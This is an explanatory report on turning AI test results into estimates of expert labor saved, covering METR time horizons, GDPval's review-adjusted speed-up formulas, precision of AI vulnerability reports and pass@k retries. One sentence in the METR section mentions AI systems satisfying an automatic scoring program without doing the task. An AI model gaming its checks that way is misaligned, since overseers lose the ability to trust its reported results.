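# Success rates, retries and human checking in estimates of the labor AI replaces

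## How AI test results become estimates of labor saved

Estimates of the labor that an AI system can replace usually start from a test. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, or experts estimate how long the tasks would take. The AI system then tries the same tasks, and the analyst credits it with the hours a person would have needed for each task it solves. Most readers find the resulting total, in hours of skilled work, more meaningful than a score of 60% on an unfamiliar test.

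An *attempt* is one complete run of an AI system at a task, and the *success rate*, p, is the share of attempts that produce an acceptable result. Labor replaced is measured in *expert-hours*, the hours a skilled person would need for the same task. A *gross estimate* is the number of expert-hours credited to the AI before subtracting its failures or the time spent checking its work. For example, an analyst who hears that a system "can do" three-hour tasks and counts three hours for every such task it receives has made a gross estimate. *Net labor saved* is the expert-hours replaced minus all the human time spent prompting the system, checking and repairing its output, and redoing what it got wrong. This includes the *review time*, R, the human time needed to judge one output, which is easy to overlook because a program does the judging on most tests.

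Much of the interest in these figures comes from computer security. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker could use, whereas an ordinary bug only makes a program misbehave. In a *bug bounty program*, a company or software project pays outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in its products. Whoever receives the reports has to *triage* them, or sort them into valid, invalid, duplicate and less serious. A result reported as valid that turns out not to be is a *false positive*, and the share of reported results that are valid is the *precision*, q. If an AI tool produces 50 reports and 10 are valid, its precision is 20%, and a reader who spends half an hour on each report needs 25 hours to identify the ten real flaws.

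Analysts of AI-assisted attackers want figures in skilled hours because a shortage of skilled people limits how many targets a group can take on. A percentage score gives little idea of how far an AI system would ease that limit. An analyst can compare hours with the size of a known group or with what the group would pay to hire help, and can use the same unit for defenders.

### Timing the experts

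The best-known method of this kind comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. Its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gathered more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average. The shortest tasks took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer tasks took eight hours and involved speeding up a program for testing stock trades by writing custom code for graphics chips.

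METR sets the length of a task at the geometric mean of the successful human times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For example, times of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours and an ordinary average of two and a half. In the original study, 21 of the 169 tasks had no human timing, so the researchers estimated their length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a later version with 228 tasks and typically about four human attempts at each. A larger share of its tasks, 29%, use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

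So the hours are less certain than they appear. People failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks in the original study (286 of 558 succeeded), and METR leaves the failures out of the timing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the AI systems' measured abilities by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

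The estimate also depends on whose hours are counted. When METR gave contractors some repair jobs from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little prior context. This may well be the right measure for an attacker, who often starts out unfamiliar with the target's systems, but it overstates how much of its own engineers' time a company would save.

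### The time horizon

METR condenses the results for each AI system into a *time horizon*: the length of task, in expert time, at which the system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The system makes several attempts at every task (eight in the original study, six in later ones). An *automatic checker*, a program that tells success from failure without a person, marks each attempt. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks down to near-certain failure on very long ones. With a little rearrangement the formula is

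p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of β. The same formula gives the odds of success as (h/t)^β, which makes it easy to see what higher reliability costs. Take a system with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1. On a 15-minute task its odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. On a two-hour task they are 1 to 2, or 33%. For odds of 99 to 1 the task must shrink to about 36 seconds.

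Those round numbers are close to what the best models of early 2025 achieved. The research group Epoch AI noted that a one-hour horizon at 50% success corresponded to around 15 minutes at 80% and, if the curve was extended, to under a minute at 99%. Across all the models in the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that measuring one would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score no more than 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

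The 50% figure also has a wide margin of error. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of tasks that the models failed, and by May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

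Expert time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. A system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Horizons also differ by type of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, so a horizon measured on programming tasks is little guide to security work until someone runs the same method on security tasks.

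### Why a horizon is not a limit for delegation

Kwa rejects the idea that a 50% horizon of X hours means every task shorter than X can be handed over to AI. METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, help to explain why. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a new two-hour task cannot tell in advance which group it falls in. Running the system again helps only on tasks where its results vary.

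According to Kwa's note, tasks that are both critical and hard to verify may need success rates of 98% or more before they are worth automating. If a mistake would be serious and hard to notice, a person has to check the whole result carefully, which can take nearly as long as doing the task.

A longer horizon does not reduce human work in proportion, either. METR argues in its note that a system needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. Ten ten-minute interventions and five twenty-minute ones both take 100 minutes. The note gives no data for this, and how far it holds will vary with the kind of work, but an analyst who assumes that doubling the horizon halves the supervision needs evidence for it.

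METR chose tasks that a program can score, but much real work has no such program. METR reports that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole. In the November 2026 update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Automatic scoring also needs human checking, so several reviewers go through suspicious runs by hand, looking for cases where the system satisfied the scoring program without doing the task.

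How much this matters outside the test is in dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with OpenAI's record of its own staff's research work and found that the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long at 80% success. That figure is rough because Naam projected the benchmark horizon from a general index of AI ability. The direction of the gap agrees with an earlier finding by Kwa and colleagues that AI agents do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

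Kwa writes that turning a horizon into a real saving requires measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing things by hand. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) took a step toward this by measuring human time directly. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster, with help from one of two AI models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study compares one AI system with another, so it does not show how long the job would take without AI.

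### A hundred three-hour tasks

Suppose an organization gives an AI system 100 tasks that would each take an expert three hours, and the system succeeds at half of them. The gross estimate of labor saved is 100 × 3, or 300 expert-hours. Since only 50 attempts succeed, the success-weighted estimate is 150 hours. But a person has to check all 100 attempts to find out which ones succeeded. If each check takes half an hour, the checking takes 50 hours and the net saving is 100 hours, a third of the gross estimate.

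Comparing total hours gives the same result. Without the AI, the experts work 300 hours. With it, they work 200, spending 50 hours on checking and 150 on doing the 50 failed tasks themselves, so the AI saves 100 hours. The example favors the AI by assuming that checks are always right, prompts take no time to write, and failed attempts do no damage. It may also underestimate the savings, because it ignores any useful work a failed attempt could have left behind. A full formula for expected time can include all of these factors.

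A success rate near one half is realistic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as summarized by Udinmwen in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), reports that AI agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. At that rate, the hundred tasks would yield 138 successful hours, or 88 after subtracting the time spent checking. The agents failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, the software that runs a trained model. With a 25% success rate and the same three-hour tasks, there would be 75 successful hours and a net saving of 25. Checking takes 50 hours in every case, which is a third of the successful hours in the first example and two thirds in the last.

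An estimated saving can become a loss depending on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Suppose the three hours are a contractor's, and the organization's own maintainer would do each task in 36 minutes. That is five times faster, the low end of the gap that METR found. The hundred tasks are then worth 60 hours of the maintainer's time, and the successful half 30. If the maintainer still needs half an hour to check each attempt, checking takes 50 hours, and the organization loses 20 hours by using the AI. A maintainer would probably check faster than a newcomer, but each check would have to take no more than 18 minutes for the organization to break even.

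An estimate of this kind therefore depends on evidence about how often attempts succeed on tasks of the same kind and length. It also depends on how much human time a retry takes, which may be none with an automatic checker but is another half hour of reading without one. Finally, it depends on who checks the output. In the example, one organization runs the AI and also pays for the review. In a bug bounty program, the person who runs the AI can submit the output unread, and whoever receives the report then has to spend hours checking it.

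## Expected time saved when the AI can fail and a person must check

In the example of the hundred tasks, a person checked every attempt and then did the failed tasks by hand. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same procedure as a formula and applies it using times and success rates for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the experts. But an expert who gave a task to GPT-5, checked the result and redid it when necessary would finish only 1.12 times faster than one working without AI.

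### What GDPval measures

GDPval tests AI models on 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task asks for a finished product such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The occupations include software developers but no computer security specialists, so the method is more useful for security than the numbers are.

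A program cannot reliably mark a nursing care plan, so OpenAI used human graders. For the 220 tasks it released publicly, experts from the same occupation compared the AI's product with the task writer's, without being told which was which. Each model made three attempts at a task, and three graders judged each attempt. Human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time.

The success rate p is the share of these comparisons that the AI won. The paper's appendix defines a win as a "better" rating, but the figures probably include ties, because its 39.0% for GPT-5 is almost the same as the 38.8% that The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* compares with a later model's rate of wins and ties. Whether or not ties count, the standard is demanding, because a usable product slightly worse than the expert's is a failure.

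The formula also needs three durations. The human time, H, is how long the experts reported needing for each task, as checked by other reviewers, and it averages 404 minutes. The review time, R, is how long graders took the first time they graded a task, and it averages 109 minutes. The model time, M, is how long the AI runs, which was about four and a half minutes for GPT-5.

### One attempt, or several

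Suppose an expert lets the AI try once, checks the result and does the task personally if it is not good enough. The expected time is

T₁ = M + R + (1 − p)H

The expert always spends M and R, and spends H only when the attempt fails. For GPT-5, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives the speed-up of 1.12. The saving is 44 minutes per task, or 11%.

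The expert could also run the AI again after a failure and take over only after n failed attempts. If every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, the expected time is

Tₙ = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − p)^n) / p + (1 − p)^n × H

The first part is the time for one checked attempt multiplied by the average number of attempts. The second part is the chance that all n attempts fail multiplied by the time to do the task by hand. If n has no limit, the second part is zero and the expected time is (M + R)/p. For GPT-5, that is 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39.

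The paper applied these formulas to four OpenAI models:

| Model | Success rate | Speed-up if nobody checks | One checked attempt | Unlimited checked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A number below 1 means that using the AI makes the expert slower. GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models, yet an expert who kept retrying it would take more than twice as long as one working alone. The savings in money were slightly larger than the savings in time. GPT-5 cut the cost of the work by a factor of 1.18 with one attempt and 1.63 with unlimited attempts.

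OpenAI claims in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that AI models complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. The claim comes from the column for unchecked work. OpenAI notes that the figures leave out human oversight, repeated attempts and the work of fitting the output into a workplace.

The formulas measure how long the expert waits for a finished product, which differs slightly from how long the expert works. An expert can do something else while the AI runs, so an estimate of net labor saved should leave out M. Leaving it out raises GPT-5's speed-up only from 1.12 to 1.14, but it matters more for models that run for half an hour or longer.

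### The break-even point and the cap

One attempt saves time when T₁ is less than H, which happens when

p > (M + R) / H

With GDPval's averages, the break-even success rate is 27% if the AI's running time is negligible and 28% if it is GPT-5's four and a half minutes. This explains the pattern in the table, since GPT-4o's success rate is far below break-even, o4-mini's is just above it, and GPT-5's is well above it.

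Retrying does not change the break-even rate. Subtracting Tₙ from H and rearranging gives

time saved = (1 − (1 − p)^n) × (H − (M + R)/p)

The first factor is the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, known as pass@k for k attempts. It is always positive and grows with every attempt. The second factor does not depend on n and is positive only when p is above the break-even rate. So if attempts are independent, retries enlarge a gain or a loss but cannot turn one into the other. A second attempt raises GPT-5's speed-up from 1.12 to 1.21 and lowers GPT-4o's from 0.87 to 0.78.

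Review time also limits how much a better model can help. As p approaches 1, the expected time approaches M + R, because someone must still review every product. Even a model that never failed and ran instantly could make the expert only 404/109, or 3.7, times faster. For a tenfold speed-up, the review would also have to take no more than 40 minutes.

At low success rates, the expert spends most of their time redoing failed work, so improving the model helps most. Doubling GPT-5's success rate to 78% would raise its speed-up from 1.12 to 2.0, whereas halving the review time would raise it only to 1.32. At a success rate of 85%, however, review takes about 64% of the expert's working time, and halving it would help nearly as much as eliminating every failure.

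### Newer success rates

AI models improved quickly on GDPval after the paper appeared. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported that the model won or tied against professionals 70.9% of the time. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported rates of 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An analyst must assume a running time to use these rates in the formula. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times as fast as the experts, so it could take up to 37 minutes per task. The table below therefore gives results for running times of 4.5 and 37 minutes, with the original 404 minutes for the task and 109 for the review.

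| Model | Wins or ties | One checked attempt, M = 4.5 | One checked attempt, M = 37 | Unlimited attempts, M = 4.5 | Unlimited attempts, M = 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.64 | 1.45 | 2.40 | 1.86 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1.75 | 1.53 | 2.52 | 1.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.09 | 1.79 | 2.86 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.32 | 1.95 | 3.02 | 2.35 |

On these assumptions, GPT-5.5 cuts the time an expert needs by about half or slightly more. GPT-5 saved 11%, and the improvement took well under a year. Without checking, the speed-up would be much larger, at least 11-fold even at the slower running time. The calculation also assumes that reviewers take as long as they did in 2025, but they might become faster as the work improves or slower if the remaining mistakes are harder to find.

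More recent results are harder to convert into a success rate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, reported scores on GDPval-AA v2, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, adapted from OpenAI's tasks. The scores are Elo ratings, which rank models against each other as chess ratings rank players. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 254 points more than GPT-5.5, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer its work in about 81% of comparisons. Its success rate against professionals has therefore probably risen above 84.9%, but nobody can derive that rate from the Elo rating. The newest model does not always score highest on this test, since Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

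### When some tasks are much harder than others

An analyst can reproduce the speed-ups in the paper's table from the average times and success rates alone. This calculation treats every task as equally likely to succeed. That doesn't change the result for a single attempt when all tasks are the same length, but it overstates the benefit of retries.

Suppose GPT-5 succeeds 78% of the time on half the tasks and never succeeds on the other half. The average success rate is still 39%, and one checked attempt still gives a speed-up of 1.12. But out of 100 first attempts, 61 fail, 50 on impossible tasks and 11 on feasible ones, so a second attempt after a failure has about a 14% chance of succeeding (11/61 × 78%).

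That is half the break-even rate, so the second attempt wastes time on average. It lowers the speed-up from 1.12 to 1.02, whereas the formula for independent attempts predicts a rise to 1.21. A third attempt lowers it to 0.91, which means the expert would be faster without the AI. An expert who kept retrying without limit would never finish the tasks the AI cannot do, so the expected time would be infinite.

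Retries can therefore determine whether using the AI saves or loses time. The expert should compare the break-even rate with the chance that the next attempt will succeed, given that the earlier ones failed. Knowing beforehand which tasks are feasible would be even better. In this example, an expert who gave the AI only the feasible half of the tasks, with one attempt at each, would be 1.33 times faster overall.

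The split into halves is invented, but real results can be similarly uneven, as METR's were for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives figures for SRE-Bench, a security test in which models work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Its three retries solved only 29% of the tasks it first failed. At GDPval's review times, a person checking those attempts would have done better to stop after the first. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so its retries solved 93% of the tasks it first failed. The value of a retry can therefore differ greatly between two models on the same test.

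Using the average task length overstates the time saved if the AI succeeds more often on shorter tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues found that success rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and declined steadily as tasks got longer. If half the tasks take two hours, with a 50% success rate, and the other half take about eleven and a half hours, with 28%, the average length is still 404 minutes and the average success rate is still 39%, but the speed-up from one attempt falls from 1.12 to 1.03.

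In that example, the AI is worth using only on the long tasks, even though it fails more often on them. At a 50% success rate, it saves an expected 60 minutes of work on a two-hour task, which is less than the 109 minutes of review. The expected saving on an 11.5-hour task is about 193 minutes before review, even with a success rate of only 28%. In practice, short tasks would probably take less time to review, so the difference between short and long tasks would be smaller.

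GDPval's task lengths vary a great deal, and the median for the 220 tasks is five hours. If a five-hour task needs the average review time, the break-even rate is 38%, which GPT-5 barely reaches. The average task length is also uncertain, because a summary table in the same appendix gives it as 9.49 hours instead of 404 minutes. The higher figure would raise GPT-5's speed-up from 1.12 to 1.24.

### Failures that the reviewer misses

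The formula assumes that the reviewer recognizes every failure. Let m be the share of failures that the reviewer misses, and L the time that a missed failure eventually costs. One attempt then takes

T₁ = M + R + (1 − p) × ((1 − m)H + mL)

If L equals H, the mistake adds only the time needed to do the task again, and the result does not change. If a mistake reaches a customer or leaves a system open to attack, L may be many times larger than H.

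Patwardhan and colleagues did not include the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which they acknowledged can be disproportionately high. They did take tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the expert and ask other experts to rate how bad the failures were. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

Since GPT-5 failed 61% of the time, catastrophic failures would make up about 1.8% of all its attempts. If a reviewer caught nine out of ten, one would get through in roughly every 550 tasks. The expert saves about 400 hours over that many tasks, so one missed catastrophic failure that led to more than 400 hours (ten working weeks) of extra work would cancel the whole saving.

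The same reasoning shows when an organization could stop reviewing. Without review, the expert saves R on every task but lets all the failures through. Review is worth its time when

R < (1 − p)(1 − m)(L − H)

With GPT-5.5's success rate and a reviewer who misses a tenth of failures, review saves time overall only if a missed failure wastes more than about 20 hours. At a success rate of 99%, that threshold rises to about 209 hours. For work where mistakes are quick to fix, good models may already be reliable enough that checking everything wastes time and the cap of 3.7 no longer applies. Checking a sample is a possible compromise. Reading one product in five reduces the average review time to 22 minutes but leaves four-fifths of the failures unread.

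Reviewers also reject good work by mistake, which adds an unnecessary H each time. In 23% of cases, the experts who rated GPT-5's failures disagreed with the original grader and thought the AI's product was better.

### Where the estimate is too harsh or too generous

Patwardhan and colleagues give several reasons why their formula may underestimate the time the AI saves. It includes no time for reviewing human work, although professionals often check their own work or have a supervisor check it. If the expert's product also needed 109 minutes of review, GPT-5's speed-up with one attempt would be 1.20 instead of 1.12, and the break-even rate would fall to 22%. GPT-4o would still make the expert slower. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that the expert's product is unsatisfactory.

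A footnote adds that the formula penalizes retries too heavily. An expert who has seen what went wrong can write a better prompt, and a second review goes faster because the task is familiar. If the second attempt succeeded half the time and took half as long to review, two attempts with GPT-5 would give a speed-up of 1.48, more than the 1.39 that the paper calculates for unlimited attempts. The paper doesn't measure these improvements because each model received only the original prompt. Better prompts also don't help with tasks that remain beyond the model's ability.

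The standard of success makes a bigger difference than either of these points. Only about 29% of the ratings of GPT-5's failures were "bad" or "catastrophic". The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but the expert's was better. If only bad and catastrophic work counts as a failure, GPT-5's success rate rises from 39% to about 82% and its speed-up from 1.12 to 2.2. The expert saves this extra time by accepting somewhat worse work, which may be fine for a slide presentation that is slightly dull but not for a security patch that leaves part of a hole open.

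The formula favors the AI by leaving out the time it takes to write the prompt, and GDPval's prompts are unusually complete. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. One checked attempt with GPT-5 saves only 44 minutes, so an expert who spends 44 extra minutes writing full instructions saves no time.

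The review time could overstate or understate how long an expert would take to check AI work on a real task. Graders had to read an unfamiliar request and its files, compare at least two products and write a detailed justification. An expert who had set the task would already know much of the background and could skip the written justification. But the graders could also see a professional's finished version beside the AI's, which makes omissions easier to notice. An expert on a real task would have no such version, because the AI is used to avoid having to produce one.

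### Lists of findings

Many security tools produce a list of possible vulnerabilities instead of one finished product. Nobody redoes a false report by hand, so the cost of failure is the time that people spend discovering that it is false. If a share q of the reports is valid, there are (1 − q)/q false reports for every valid one. Therefore

human time per valid finding = time on a true report + time on a false report × (1 − q)/q

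When true and false reports take equally long to check, this simplifies to the checking time divided by q. This is the GDPval formula for unlimited attempts, with precision in place of the success rate and the AI's running time left out. The table shows the result when every report takes an hour to check, and when a reader can dismiss a false report in 15 minutes.

| Precision (q) | False reports per valid one | Hours per valid finding, one hour for every report | Hours per valid finding, 15 minutes for a false report |
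|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 20 | 5.8 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Small improvements in precision save more time when precision is low. If every report takes an hour to check, going from 5% to 15% saves more than 13 hours per valid finding, while going from 90% to 100% saves about seven minutes. The time spent on each false report also matters most when precision is low. At 5%, dismissing false reports quickly cuts the checking time per valid finding by more than two-thirds. But a plausible false report may well take longer to check than a true one, because a reader can stop after confirming a real flaw but has to rule out every way a false one might be real.

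A list of reported flaws saves labor only if checking it takes less time than finding the same flaws unaided. If an expert needs ten hours to find one vulnerability unaided and one hour to check a report, more than 10% of the reports must be correct for the list to save time. At 5% precision, the expert would spend an average of 20 hours checking reports for each real flaw, twice as long as finding one unaided. Such a list could still be useful if it contained flaws the expert would never have found, but it would not save labor.

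Readers can also dismiss valid reports by mistake, particularly after a long run of false ones. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the valid reports, the human time per confirmed finding rises by a quarter, from 20 hours to 25 at 5% precision. An automatic checker can help by discarding false reports before anyone reads them. If it discarded every false report and kept every true one, each valid finding would take only the time to read one report, however many false ones the AI produced.

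## Retries, pass@k and the quality of the checker

An automatic checker also lets an AI system retry without taking up anyone's time, so a low success rate matters much less. Analysts describe the effect of retries with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Pass^k*, the probability that all k attempts succeed, matters most when nobody will look at the output before it takes effect.

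For a single task with success rate p, and attempts that do not affect one another,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

At a success rate of 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 44 attempts give 99%. An agent that handles 90% of customer requests correctly has only a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right.

### Estimating the two measures

Nobody knows the true p of a task, so researchers estimate both measures from a limited number of attempts. The standard method for pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short programming problems. They generated n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed the problem's tests, and calculated

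pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k and estimated it as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups that contain only successes. Both estimates are then averages over all the tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, had a single-attempt success rate of about 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks but a pass^8 below 25%.

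Suppose 2 of 10 attempts at a task succeed. Of the 252 possible groups of five attempts, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 67%. Chen and colleagues showed that the simpler formula is biased. According to *The Retry Tax* (2026), it understates the chance of success and, when the limit is three or more attempts, overstates how many attempts the system will make, so it makes retrying look worse than it is.

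### Who finds the success

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues compare this to having an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples. Pass@k can therefore be used to estimate the labor AI replaces only if a person or a program can pick out a successful attempt, and the human time required depends on which of them does it.

With an automatic checker, finding a successful attempt takes no human time, although someone may still want to read the output that passed. A person who reviews attempts one at a time and stops at the first success needs 1/p reviews on average. A person has to review all k attempts when the job is to choose the best of several acceptable outputs, or when stopping early would leave valid results unread, as with a list of possible vulnerabilities.

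The table shows the time this takes if each review lasts half an hour and the system makes enough attempts for a 99% chance of success.

| Success rate | Attempts needed | Automatic checker | Person reviewing in turn, on average | Person reviewing every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 0 | 5 hours | 22 hours |
| 50% | 7 | 0 | 1 hour | 3.5 hours |
| 90% | 2 | 0 | 33 minutes | 1 hour |

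If a task would take an expert three hours, a system with a 10% success rate saves nearly all of that time when a program checks the attempts. It wastes about two hours when a person reviews the attempts one at a time until one succeeds, because 10% is below the break-even rate, and 19 hours when a person reviews all 44. Its pass@44 is 99% in all three cases.

Software without access to proper tests is much worse than the oracle at picking a correct program. Chen and colleagues found that an improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the tests to pick a program, but only 44.5% when they picked the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, which is about a sixth of the gain they got by using the tests.

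Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found a wider gap in *Large Language Monkeys*, where they generated up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 82.9% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts and 98.44% at least once in 10,000. They also tried selecting one answer per problem, by picking the most common answer or by using a second model to score the answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems solved. Picking the most common answer misses a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts.

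Those models are long outdated, but polling newer ones has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

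### Why retries achieve less than the formula predicts

Brown and colleagues also tested retries on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems from public software projects, where each project's own tests serve as the checker. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt, 29.6% within five and 56% within 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt result at the time. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved 58% of them within five attempts and practically all of them within 250.

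The formula fails because the average again combines easy and hard problems. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share something that affects their success, such as the difficulty of the task, pass@k is lower and pass^k is higher than the average success rate implies. Retries therefore solve fewer tasks, and the system is more consistent, than expected.

Recent models show both effects. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made eight attempts at each auditing task and passed 69% of the attempts. It passed 87% of the tasks at least once and 44% all eight times. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 69% chance of passing, those figures would have been nearly 100% and only 5%. The model never passed 13% of the tasks, and retries could make a difference only on the 43% that it passed on some attempts but not others.

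Models with similar average success rates can differ greatly in consistency. On this test, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 28% of attempts and Kimi K3 passed 29%, but Gemini passed 18% of the tasks all eight times, while Kimi did not pass any task all eight times. An organization that could recognize Gemini's reliable tasks in advance could give them to Gemini with little checking, but it would always need a person or an automated checker to find Kimi's successes.

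The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. *Bank-World* (2026) gave a Gemini model and a Claude Opus model eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Gemini passed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while Opus passed 17 at least once and six all eight times. Opus would be the better choice without a perfect checker, and Gemini would be slightly more useful with one, although a difference of two tasks could be chance.

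Models have been slow to become more consistent across repeated runs of the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two tests, one of general research tasks and one of airline customer service. Even with the newest models, it remained hard to predict from one run to the next whether a model would succeed on a given task. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

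A rule of thumb in *UpSkill* (2026) converts correlated attempts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective attempts = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts. If ρ is 0.3, ten attempts are worth about 2.7 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. The rule is crude, as the paper acknowledges, but it shows how quickly the value of retries can run out.

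Switching to another model can help more than retrying with the same one. In *RetryRoute* (2026), a study of image editing, one model passed only 14.3% of its second attempts after a failure, while a different model passed 43.6% of the same requests. With eight attempts, the first model reached a success rate of 80.4%, but it would have reached almost 100% if the attempts had been independent.

Different models often fail at the same request. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 successive requests. Depending on the model, the agents completed 38–67% of the chains on the first attempt and 60–84% within eight attempts. When two models failed the same chain, they first went wrong at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if their failures were independent. On 19 of the chains, every model failed all eight attempts.

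### Retrying with feedback

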